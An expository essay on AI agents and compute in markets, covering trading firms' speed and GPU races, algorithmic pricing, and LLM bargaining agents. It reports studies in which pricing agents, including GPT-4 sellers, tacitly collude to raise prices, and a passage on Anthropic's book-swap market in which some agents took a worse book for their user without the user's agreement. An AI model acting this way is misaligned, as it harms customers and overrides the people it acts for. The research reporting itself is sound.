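The best real test came from a change in the opposite direction. In March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from holding an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. It had been the only large exchange to trade mainly through such auctions. Indriawan and colleagues compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea, before and after the switch.

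Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4 percent relative to Korea, as the theory predicts. But the rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profit, fell by 10.9 percent, perhaps because they could now sell unwanted shares at once instead of waiting for the next auction. Overall, investors paid 5.1 percent more. The increase came from the most heavily traded companies, while for less-traded companies the two effects cancelled out. Whether prices became more accurate depended on the measure.

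Other studies of the same switch reached more favourable conclusions. In a study that Aldridge summarises, Lee, Riccò and Wang found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports narrower spreads, more trading and steadier prices. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-speed trading firms, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

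The pandemic makes all of these results less certain, because it reached world markets in the same weeks as the switch. To reduce this problem, Indriawan and colleagues left out February to April and paired each Taiwanese company with a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility, so their estimate is the more convincing one for large companies. But none of the studies tests the actual proposal, an auction every tenth of a second. Taiwan held its auctions every five seconds, which probably made their disadvantages much larger, and the shorter interval might have been enough to stop the races.

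#### Auctions in Europe and America

European exchanges offer frequent auctions alongside continuous trading. The auctions grew after the European Union limited "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they are carried out. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links the auctions to smaller losses by market makers to informed or faster traders. But the limits on dark trading made it harder to trade overall, and the auctions only partly offset this.

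It is also doubtful that the European auctions set prices. According to Aldridge, the EU's markets regulator found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of the orders sent to them copied a reference price from elsewhere. Such an auction may protect its users, but if everyone joined, there would be no price to copy. The same regulator reported in April 2026 that continuous trading had lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to frequent auctions and partly to ordinary end-of-day auctions.

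In the United States, the exchange operator Cboe got permission in 2021 to hold frequent auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside the continuous market. Another exchange, IEX, instead slows all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. But as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes, no major exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions.

Exchanges probably allow the races because they profit from them. They earn more when people trade more, and in Taiwan trading rose after the switch to continuous trading. In London, a fifth of the volume came from races. An exchange that ended them would lose fees on those trades, and fast firms would have little reason to pay it for quick data and a spot close to its computers. So the racing firms may be stuck in a race that most of them would be better off without.

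### From speed to chips

Trading firms have since turned to GPUs, chips originally made for graphics that are now the standard equipment for training AI models. McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, describes a shift from hardware built for speed to hardware for machine learning, and adds that the firms Optiver and Hudson River Trading are setting up AI laboratories.

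The models that run on these chips are learning agents, or at least the forecasting part of one. They search prices, news and other data for patterns that help predict where a price is going. They're slower than a fixed rule. Khoury, who works on AI at Hudson River Trading, says in Blockworks' newsletter *Trading toward AGI* that beyond a certain point, a model can predict better only by taking longer. A very good forecast of the next second is useless if it takes two seconds to produce. As models improve, firms therefore expect to forecast further ahead, where a short delay no longer matters.

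The biggest known buyer is Jane Street, a trading firm founded in 2000 and now one of the world's largest market makers. One of its data centres in Texas contains 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, according to the firm's newsletter, *Street View*. Yang's *Jane Street Plans to Build Its Own Data Centre* (2026, in Chinese), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the firm's total at tens of thousands of GPUs and quotes Ron Minsky, who co-leads its technology group, as expecting hundreds of thousands before long. The firm wants ten times its current computing power. It has begun talking to other companies about building data centres with another 100 to 200 megawatts, though it hasn't settled on a location or final size.

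Jane Street also rents computing power, including $6 billion worth from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Blockworks. Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of a five-year contract with Crusoe, another cloud company. If the $13 billion is paid evenly, that contract alone costs $2.6 billion a year, about half the estimated worldwide prize for speed races in shares.

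Jane Street can afford it. Its trading revenue was a record $39.6 billion in 2025, and $16.1 billion in the first three months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Winning races in the stock market can explain only a fraction of this. The highest annual estimate for such races by Aquilina and colleagues, $11.4 billion worldwide in the turbulent year 2020, is less than a third of Jane Street's 2025 revenue. Speed in other markets may add something, but most of the money must come from sources other than speed.

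### Do the chips earn the money?

The timing gives some reason to doubt that Jane Street earns so much because it has so many chips. The Crusoe contract and the planned data centres came after the record year, so they can't have caused it, and Yang presents the profits as what makes the spending possible. The chips Jane Street already had may have contributed, but nobody outside the firm knows how much.

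Other factors could also explain a good year. In London, daily trading volume accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in race profits, and market makers in general earn more when markets are busy. Jane Street also has a lot of capital and unusually good staff. The effect of staff is especially hard to separate from that of computing power, because buying chips helps a firm attract skilled people. McMurray writes that more computing power makes a trading firm a more interesting place to work, and a bigger stock of GPUs usually leads to more hiring in machine learning.

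Minsky says that the available computing power limits many of the firm's new ideas and experiments. He is in a position to know, and a firm would be unlikely to spend $13 billion on something useless. But researchers nearly always want more computing power than they have, and a video about an impressive data centre is also a good way to recruit them.

Researchers could settle the question for speed because the weather took away some firms' advantage at random. There has been no similar event for chips so far. A late chip delivery might work, if it affected one firm but not its rivals for reasons unrelated to any of them. Jane Street could also test this itself by giving some randomly chosen research teams twice the usual computing power for a few months and comparing how well their forecasts and other teams' hold up on new data. If it has done this, it has good reasons not to disclose the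 result.

Profits could also pay for chips that bring in further profits. The proposed fishery experiment would use a windfall to test for this loop. Jane Street's figures are what one would expect if the loop existed, but also if the firm had two very good years and spent part of the money on computers.

It is even less clear whether the buying is an arms race. Jane Street's rivals are buying too. Yang reports that they rent chips from new cloud companies and trade in second-hand chips. Hudson River Trading trains its models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. But a pure arms race would not raise the firms' combined earnings, and the one firm with published figures here has doubled its revenue. Without its rivals' figures, nobody can tell whether that growth came at their expense or the whole industry is growing.

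If trading firms do end up in a race for computing power, it could last longer than their race for speed. The speed of light limits how much time a firm can save between Chicago and New York, but there is no such limit on how many chips it can buy. Lenders may stop the race sooner. The Information's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* reports that even a data-centre debt deal connected with Jane Street has gone badly.

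### What a better forecast is worth

The speed race is wasteful because the information is already public. Everyone has seen the futures price jump and the share price will follow in a moment, so the race only decides who makes £40 from the delay. Forecasting can avoid this waste, because a forecast may contain something that nobody knew.

Suppose a trading firm uses satellite images to work out that the wheat harvest will be poor, two weeks before anyone else. It buys wheat, and the price goes up. The higher price gives millers two more weeks to find other supplies and farmers elsewhere two more weeks to decide what to sow. Some of them will make better decisions. The firm's profit comes from the people who sold it wheat too cheaply, but the world also gains from those better decisions, and that gain could be larger or smaller than the profit.

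Now suppose the same firm uses its model to detect that a pension fund is partway through a large purchase that will keep pushing the price up for the next ten minutes. The firm buys first and sells to the fund at a higher price. No miller or farmer learns anything useful from this trade, and the pensioners are worse off. But it requires an equally good model and can be equally profitable, so profit alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

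How far ahead a model looks is a better clue to whether the spending does any good. Hardly anyone outside the market can change their plans because a price is right three seconds early, but three weeks can make a real difference. Jane Street holds some positions for seconds and others for weeks, and Yang writes that it is moving towards longer periods and more complicated strategies. If chips push trading firms in that direction, spending on chips is more likely to do some good than spending on cables was. The firms might still spend too much, since five firms that discover the poor harvest on the same day have each paid for the same news.

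Ordinary investors could also gain or lose through the spread. In the earlier example, ten traders a day knew something that the market maker didn't. If better models raise that number to fifteen, the market maker has to widen its margin from 1 penny to about 1.19 pence to break even. If the market maker has the better model and only five traders a day know something it doesn't, it can cut the margin to 0.79 pence. Auctions every tenth of a second would not protect investors from the wider margin, because a trader who has known about the harvest for two weeks can wait for the next auction.

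## Shops and petrol stations that let algorithms set prices

When a trading firm buys faster equipment, its rivals win fewer races to trade. Better pricing software in one shop may instead help its rivals. If a seller can respond to every price cut at once, cutting prices stops being worthwhile for its rival, and both sellers can charge more. Better agents would then weaken competition between firms, and customers would pay higher prices.

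Software that sets prices is common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the best-known experiment in this field, cite a finding that more than a third of vendors of Amazon's best-selling items had automated their pricing by 2015.

### How a program learns not to undercut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers of similar products. With the model's numbers scaled to everyday amounts, each product costs its seller €10, and each of 100 daily customers buys one product or neither. If each seller picks its most profitable price given the other's, both charge the competitive price of about €14.70 and earn about €220 a day. A single owner of both shops would charge about €19.30 and earn €340 a day from each. But if two separate sellers charged that much, either could drop to €16.50 and earn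 €410, leaving the other with €190.

So undercutting brings in an extra €70 for one day. If both sellers then fall back to the competitive price, each earns €120 a day less than before, which wipes out the gain by the next evening. Sellers who expect this can keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

The sellers in the experiment were two copies of a Q-learning program, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learner. Each could charge one of 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. The program kept a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, 3,375 entries in all. Each entry estimated the profit from charging that price in that situation, including profits in later rounds, which counted slightly less.

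After every round, the program updates one entry. Suppose the entry for the price it just charged is 5,000, the price earned €340, and the best entry in the row for the new situation is 6,000. If the program values profit one round later at 95 percent of profit now, its new estimate is 340 + 0.95 × 6,000 = 6,040. With a learning rate of 15 percent, it moves the entry 15 percent of the way to that estimate, to 0.85 × 5,000 + 0.15 × 6,040 = 5,156. The program picks prices at random at first, but it gradually experiments less and usually charges the price with the highest entry.

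If the rival tends to respond to low prices with low prices, a price cut leads to a row with poor entries, and the corrections gradually lower the entry for cutting too. This happens even though nothing in the table represents cooperation.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the programs. Average profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or roughly €300 to €325 a day in the example. A price cut led to a short period of low prices, then a gradual return to the old ones. Collusion was lower with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

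The most convincing evidence is that the gain shrank to 16 percent when the programs were short-sighted. With the weight on the next round's profit cut from 95 to 35 percent, the threat of later losses hardly counted. Most of the remaining gain may come from limiting the programs to 15 prices, since charging the nearest available price above the competitive one yields about 12 percent.

### 850,000 rounds

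With medium settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 97 years to complete that many rounds. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study in which collusion broke down when the programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much.

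Some economists doubt that the programs learn to collude. The programs may instead stop trying low prices too early, an explanation that Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss in *An Economy of AI Agents*. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. However, Calvano and colleagues checked whether either program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. In the setting they examined most closely, neither could in about half of the sessions, and in the others the missed profit was usually tiny. Programs that had overlooked a profitable price cut would have done worse on this check. The evidence suggests that some simple learners do learn to collude, but that this depends a lot on their design.

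Customers pay the same high prices whether the programs collude or reach those prices by mistake. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that sellers in the United States generally break no law if their programs reach high prices without communicating, because collusion legally requires an agreement.

### Sellers run by language models

The objection about training time is much weaker for language models, because they have been trained on text about pricing before the first round begins. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two sellers run by GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, in runs of only 300 rounds and without any instruction to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) adds that seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues also inserted worries about price wars into the models' reasoning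 and reran the market from that point. Prices rose significantly, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

The sellers in that experiment used the same model, but the warning about learning agents concerns unequal ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests unequal sellers. Two equal sellers charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 7 percent when one seller had less data on its rival's past prices, and to 10 percent when one pursued only immediate profit. Unequal model size made little difference. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, the larger model raised its price, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level. The markup also fell with more sellers, to only 3 percent with five equal ones.

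The seller that leads prices up may not profit the most. Lee put four sellers in each market and ran them on four companies' cheapest models, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Four copies of Claude earned 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four copies of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of GPT earned none of it, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up the most but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Lee chose models of similar scale and cost, so the experiment doesn't test whether a more powerful model gives its owner an advantage. Still, if the larger model in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues also lost profit by leading prices up, its additional compute may have helped its rival more than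 its owner.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to the authorities in real time, so the price data are excellent, but nobody publishes a list of which stations use the software.

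Assad and colleagues used stations' behaviour to infer which ones had adopted pricing software, as two of the researchers explain (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software came on the market.

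Stations that adopted pricing algorithms may also be better run than others, which would distort a simple comparison. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that the brand's headquarters helped with the costs, which has little to do with how well any one station is managed.

On average, adoption raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15 percent. The main result is that in places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. The 2021 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which identified adopters by three habits instead of four and counted more of them, gives figures for pairs of rivals. Average margins did not change if only one station adopted, but if both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents,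 or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode earned no more after adopting. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have helped these stations too. The timing also fits learning. According to the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both rivals had adopted. From then on, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A year is very short by the standards of the Q-learning experiment, but the commercial programs start with historical data instead of an empty table.

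The weak point is that adoption is guessed from changes in the stations' pricing habits, and some stations may have changed them for other reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows which rivals bought the same program. If a single supplier's software sets both prices, the result is weaker evidence that independent agents learn not to undercut each other. Even so, it is hard to think of another explanation for margins rising where all local rivals changed their habits but not where only one did.

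A petrol station's margins rose only when its rivals had the software too, so for a station deciding whether to buy it, this is the reverse of an arms race. The data cover prices but not litres sold, so they can't rule out that a lone adopter gained customers.

### One fast shop and one slow shop

Prices can also rise without any learning. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens for a year and a half, but they don't reveal which retailer is which. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fast ones changed their prices for the same product more often (13 percent more at one and 34 percent more at the other).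 Slower retailers charged more for the same product. The daily one charged about 10 percent more than the fastest, and the weekly ones charged 28 and 33 percent more.

In their model, a faster rival can make a slow shop raise its prices. Suppose two shops have no costs, each sells 100 units a day when their prices are equal, and each dollar of price difference moves 10 sales a day to the cheaper shop. If neither shop is faster, both charge $10 and earn $1,000 a day. A shop that raised its price to $11 would sell only 90 units and earn $990.

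Now suppose one shop can react at once while the other is stuck with its price for a week. The fast shop's most profitable price is always $5 plus half of the slow shop's price. If the slow shop charges $11, the fast one goes up to $10.50. The slow shop loses only 5 customers and earns 11 × 95 = $1,045, so raising its price is now profitable. Its earnings keep rising until its price reaches $15, when it sells 75 units and earns $1,125. The fast shop then charges $12.50, sells 125 units and earns about $1,563.

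Both shops gain, but the faster one gains more. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, a slightly slower firm loses almost every race.

This changes how fast a pricing algorithm the shops want to buy. Brown and MacKay analyse a case in which a shop can update its price once or twice per period.

| Who updates twice | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000 | $1,000 |
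| Only B | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If shops A and B are both slow, either would pay up to $210 to become the fast one. But once B is fast, A would lose $80 by catching up, even if the upgrade were free. If both are fast, one would even pay to become slower. So shops do not all race to the highest speed, but they may still compete over who gets to be the fast one. If two shops upgrade at the same time without knowing each other's plans, both waste their money.

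The five retailers updated their prices at different speeds throughout, as the model predicts. This is weak support for the model, because the slower retailers may just have old computer systems or find it hard to reorganise.

The result also depends on the shops differing only in speed. Software can instead tie a shop's price to its rival's by a fixed rule. If both shops charge $10 plus a third of the other's price, both end up charging $15 and earning $1,500, and neither can earn more by changing its own rule. It's then in both shops' interest to have the software. Many other rules are possible, so the model shows that such high prices can last but doesn't predict that they will occur. MacKay now calls the wider problem "algorithmic coercion". In WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026), he says prices could even rise so high that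 customers would be better off if the sellers colluded. His research did not look into which companies price this way.

### Sellers gain and buyers pay

To estimate the effect on the five retailers, Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of the model to their data and compared it with a simulated market in which all five set prices at the same time. The differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 percent and total profits by 9.6 percent. The fastest retailer's profit rose by 22 percent, and the profits of the two slowest rose by about 4 percent each. Customers' benefit, meaning what the products were worth to them minus what they paid, fell by 4.1 percent. If the same held for all personal care products that these retailers sell online, customers would lose about $300 million a year. These simulated figures depend on market shares estimated from Google searches and on the assumption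 that all five retailers have the same costs.

The better-equipped firm gains more, but this hardly changes the gap between the firms. The Gini coefficient of the five retailers' simulated profits is 0.129 without the differences in speed and 0.135 with them. More money moves from customers to the firms' owners than between firms. Since richer people own most shares and nearly everyone buys medicine, this probably widens the gap between rich and poor, though only slightly at these amounts. Customers whose pension funds own shares in the retailers get a little of the money back.

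The first link, the shift in production, is weak in this case. Pricing software changes what customers pay for a product far more than how anyone makes it, and it needs little compute. Even with the most expensive of Lee's four models, writing out one pricing decision costs less than a tenth of a cent. Know-how may be scarcer than compute, since Brown and MacKay think slow retailers would have to change how they work even with the same hardware and software as the fast ones. The evidence on petrol stations and retailers doesn't show rivals spending more and more to get ahead of each other.

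Pricing software sometimes helps customers, too. In the working paper on petrol, stations without local competitors lowered their highest prices after adopting the software. Fisher (2025), a competition lawyer, mentions evidence that landlords' software can bring rents down faster in a recession. He also cites theoretical work in which better forecasts give cartel members a reason to undercut the cartel when demand is high.

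Researchers only partly know which customers pay more. In Germany, drivers pay more where all the local stations have adopted pricing algorithms. Among the five American retailers, the two that set prices weekly charge the most, but the software isn't the main reason. In the simulation, they would charge 32 and 36 percent more than the fastest retailer even if all five set prices at the same time, because more of their customers don't consider buying elsewhere. Differences in pricing speed raise their prices by only about 2 percent. Customers of the second-fastest retailer, one of the cheaper sites, face the largest increase, 10 percent.

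Neither study has data on customers' incomes. An extra €2 per tank matters more to a driver on a low wage than to a rich one, but many of the poorest people don't have a car. For medicines, the slow retailers charge the highest prices. If their customers are mostly older or poorer people who don't compare prices online, those groups pay the most, although the software accounts for little of the difference.

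## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

Shoppers who rarely compare prices could have an agent compare them and haggle on their behalf. If sellers have agents too, the price depends on which side has the better one. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested this kind of bargaining in a week-long market for second-hand belongings, where agents did all the trading for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026).

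Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which got $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in during the trading, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

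The market ran in four parallel versions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest, instead. The participants didn't know how the versions differed, and only one version, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Because chance decided who got the weaker model, people with better things to sell were no more likely to have the stronger one. No test of the trading firms' chips has controlled for such differences as well.

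In the mixed versions, people with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in fewer than six. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. At about $2.50 per deal, the weaker model would cost its user roughly $14 over the whole market, not counting the deals it missed.

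Opus agents may get part of their price advantage by finding keener buyers rather than by haggling better. Their users benefit either way.

### A loss that few people noticed

Afterwards, the participants rated how fair the deals were on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed versions and Opus in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

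The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that did well in both roles would have pushed the ratings in opposite directions, leaving the average near 4. The rankings don't have this problem, but a sample of only 28 people could miss a real preference. Still, these people saw all four results side by side. In a real market they would have seen only one, and someone who sold a lamp for $17 wouldn't know that a better agent would have got $20.

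All of this evidence comes from volunteers at an AI company, who traded mostly cheap things with colleagues using their employer's money. A car dealer's agent would presumably bargain harder against a customer. Both models came from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its strongest model gets better deals.

The company has since run a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices swapped books. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports re-running each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and finding again that the model mattered more. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to ifeng Tech's *No More Haggling for Yourself?* (2026, in Chinese), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took a book lower on their user's list so that everyone would get one. This helped the other participants,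 but the agents' users hadn't necessarily agreed to it.

### Does a larger model bargain better?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three companies haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. In a separate test, they compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions got better prices as buyers and as sellers.

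The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount from the retail price varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5, the weakest of the nine models, was selling, but by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, while weak sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less.

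Part of this gap between the roles comes from the set-up. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled about 6 percent below the retail price, so a weak buyer who pays the full retail price doesn't lose much. A weak seller may sell at the wholesale cost or below it. In Project Deal, where a used lamp had no retail price to serve as a reference, the two roles mattered about equally.

Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with haggling. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters exceeded the buyer's budget in 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would mostly hurt people who are short of money. But agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first affordable price. Their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller than those of agents with tight budgets, though some of that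 gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a low price.

#### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results. They tested five older models as buyers in nine kinds of market, some with only one seller and most with lying possible. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.26 on their score, about the same as the newer GPT-4o at 1.25. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 1.38, clearly beat the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.04.

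The studies by Oh and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because Oh and colleagues' score covers more than money. It gives roughly equal weight to how much the buyer saved, how far the buyer moved the seller's opening price, and how closely the product matched what the user wanted. Oh and colleagues chose these weights to fit the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. This is a sensible way to judge a shopping assistant, but a model can score well by buying the right drone at a mediocre price. In a test that reported price separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average for a camera and Flash paid $481. Oh and colleagues also scored only buyers, and Zhu and colleagues found that the model matters less in that role.

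*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies negotiations in which a buyer and a seller must agree on how many units to order and how much to pay for them. The quantity affects their joint profit, so a good agent can increase the total as well as its own share. Nine recent models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The companies' flagship models achieved 98.9 percent of the largest possible joint profit, and their weakest models achieved 91.0 percent. In 19 percent of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts on which one side lost money. The flagship models never did this when they faced copies of themselves.

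Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one made more profit whether it was buying or selling. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger model did better by holding out longer before it agreed. Between companies, a model's rank was a poor guide to its share of the profit. Alibaba's flagship kept 27 percent of the profit when it sold to the other two flagships, whereas Google's took 67 percent when it bought from its rivals.

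The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models divide the gains more evenly. When two copies of Google's flagship model bargained with each other, the buyer got 54 percent of the gains. With two copies of Alibaba's flagship, the buyer got 91 percent, a much more lopsided split than Alibaba's weakest model produced. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) similarly found that Claude was more likely than the other models to reach deals that left no joint gain unused, but that those deals often favoured one side heavily.

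The agents' patience, a setting that anyone can change, affected the split more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told the agents how much of their profit they would lose with each further round, and the more patient side usually got more. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 percent when the buyer was the impatient side to 67 percent when the seller was. Both agents knew each other's patience, though, so this is partly the effect of a strong bargaining position, which an employer that can wait for months has even without a good agent.

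#### Compute or know-how

Newer models still differ in how much they gain from bargaining. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 models, and those that nearly always closed a deal captured between 52 and 69 percent of the available gain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the leading models' shares varied by up to 50 percentage points, and attributed the variation to strategy rather than size.

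Even if strategy is what counts, a skilled team may not be able to teach a small model to bargain like a large one. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller with 2.3 billion parameters improved with training but scored 0.460, still below the 0.525 of a model with 12 billion parameters and without that training. This result covers only one training method and one pair of sizes. The safest conclusion from all these studies is that a larger model from the same family usually gets a better price, but that size is a poor guide to which of two companies' models will win.

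### Upgrades that cancel out

Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $10 for a desk and a buyer would pay up to $30. With equally good agents they settle on $20, so each gains $10. A stronger agent costs an extra $1 per deal and moves the price by $2.50 in its user's favour, about as much as in Project Deal.

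| Who buys the stronger agent | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Only the buyer | $11.50 | $7.50 |
| Only the seller | $7.50 | $11.50 |
| Both | $9.00 | $9.00 |

Upgrading costs each side $1 and leaves it $1.50 better off, whatever the other side does. But if both upgrade, the price returns to $20 and each has lost the $1. If they decided together, neither would upgrade, so the $2 they spend counts as arms-race spending, as in the contest between two firms buying compute. Each would pay up to $2.50 to avoid falling behind, so an AI company could charge the pair almost $5 in total for upgrades that leave the price unchanged.

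The estimates come close to this. In Project Deal, replacing two Haiku agents with two Opus agents would raise the price by only 23 cents, if the effects for buyer and seller add up. The extra deals may also cancel out, since the version that led to real exchanges, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three versions averaged 199.

Liang and Xu's pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini have the same structure. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer gets 42 percent of the profit. If the buyer upgrades to GPT-5.2, its share rises to 52 percent. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 38 percent, less than it had at the start. Going back to GPT-5-mini would reduce the buyer's share further, to 35 percent.

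The desk example leaves out the value that good agents create. In Liang and Xu's experiment, moving from the weakest models to the flagships raised joint profit by about 9 percent. Applied to the $20 that the desk's buyer and seller gain together, that is about $1.70, less than the $2 they spend. If the upgrade cost 50 cents each, both would be glad to have made it, and the spending would be ordinary investment. So whether upgrading is a race depends on what the model costs and on how much the two sides have to settle besides the price of the good. A supply contract leaves much more room for creating value than the sale of a desk does.

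#### Has anyone seen it happen?

Nobody seems to have observed buyers and sellers upgrading their bargaining agents in response to each other. In the experiments, the researchers chose who got which model. In Project Deal, 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but that isn't evidence that they would pay more for a stronger one.

The closest example is the struggle over access to websites. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites block automated visitors, developers build agents that get around the blocks, and the websites respond with new defences. Both sides spend money on measures that largely undo each other. But this struggle is over whether agents can use a site at all, and an agent that gets in still has to negotiate for its customer.

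Job applications are closer to the desk example. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can leave everyone worse off even when each person has good reason to use one. They note that applying for jobs has become so easy that many firms now receive several times as many applications as they used to. Applicants compete by sending more applications rather than by buying better agents. Each improves their own chances this way, but the number of jobs stays the same and employers have more to read.

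A race between customers and shops may never start, because customers would have to notice that they are losing. Companies can easily find out whether they are. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. A company with that many contracts can try two models side by side, as Anthropic did, and keep the one that gets better terms. Someone who buys a car every eight years makes too few deals to run that test. More likely, companies will upgrade and their customers won't, which would widen the gap between them without any race.

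### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues use "agentic inequality" to mean differences in access to agents and the resulting differences in power and outcomes. They divide it into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use an agent, which depends on money, language, skill and what is for sale. Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and which other systems the agent can operate. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Everyone in Project Deal had exactly one agent, so the experiment tested only quality.

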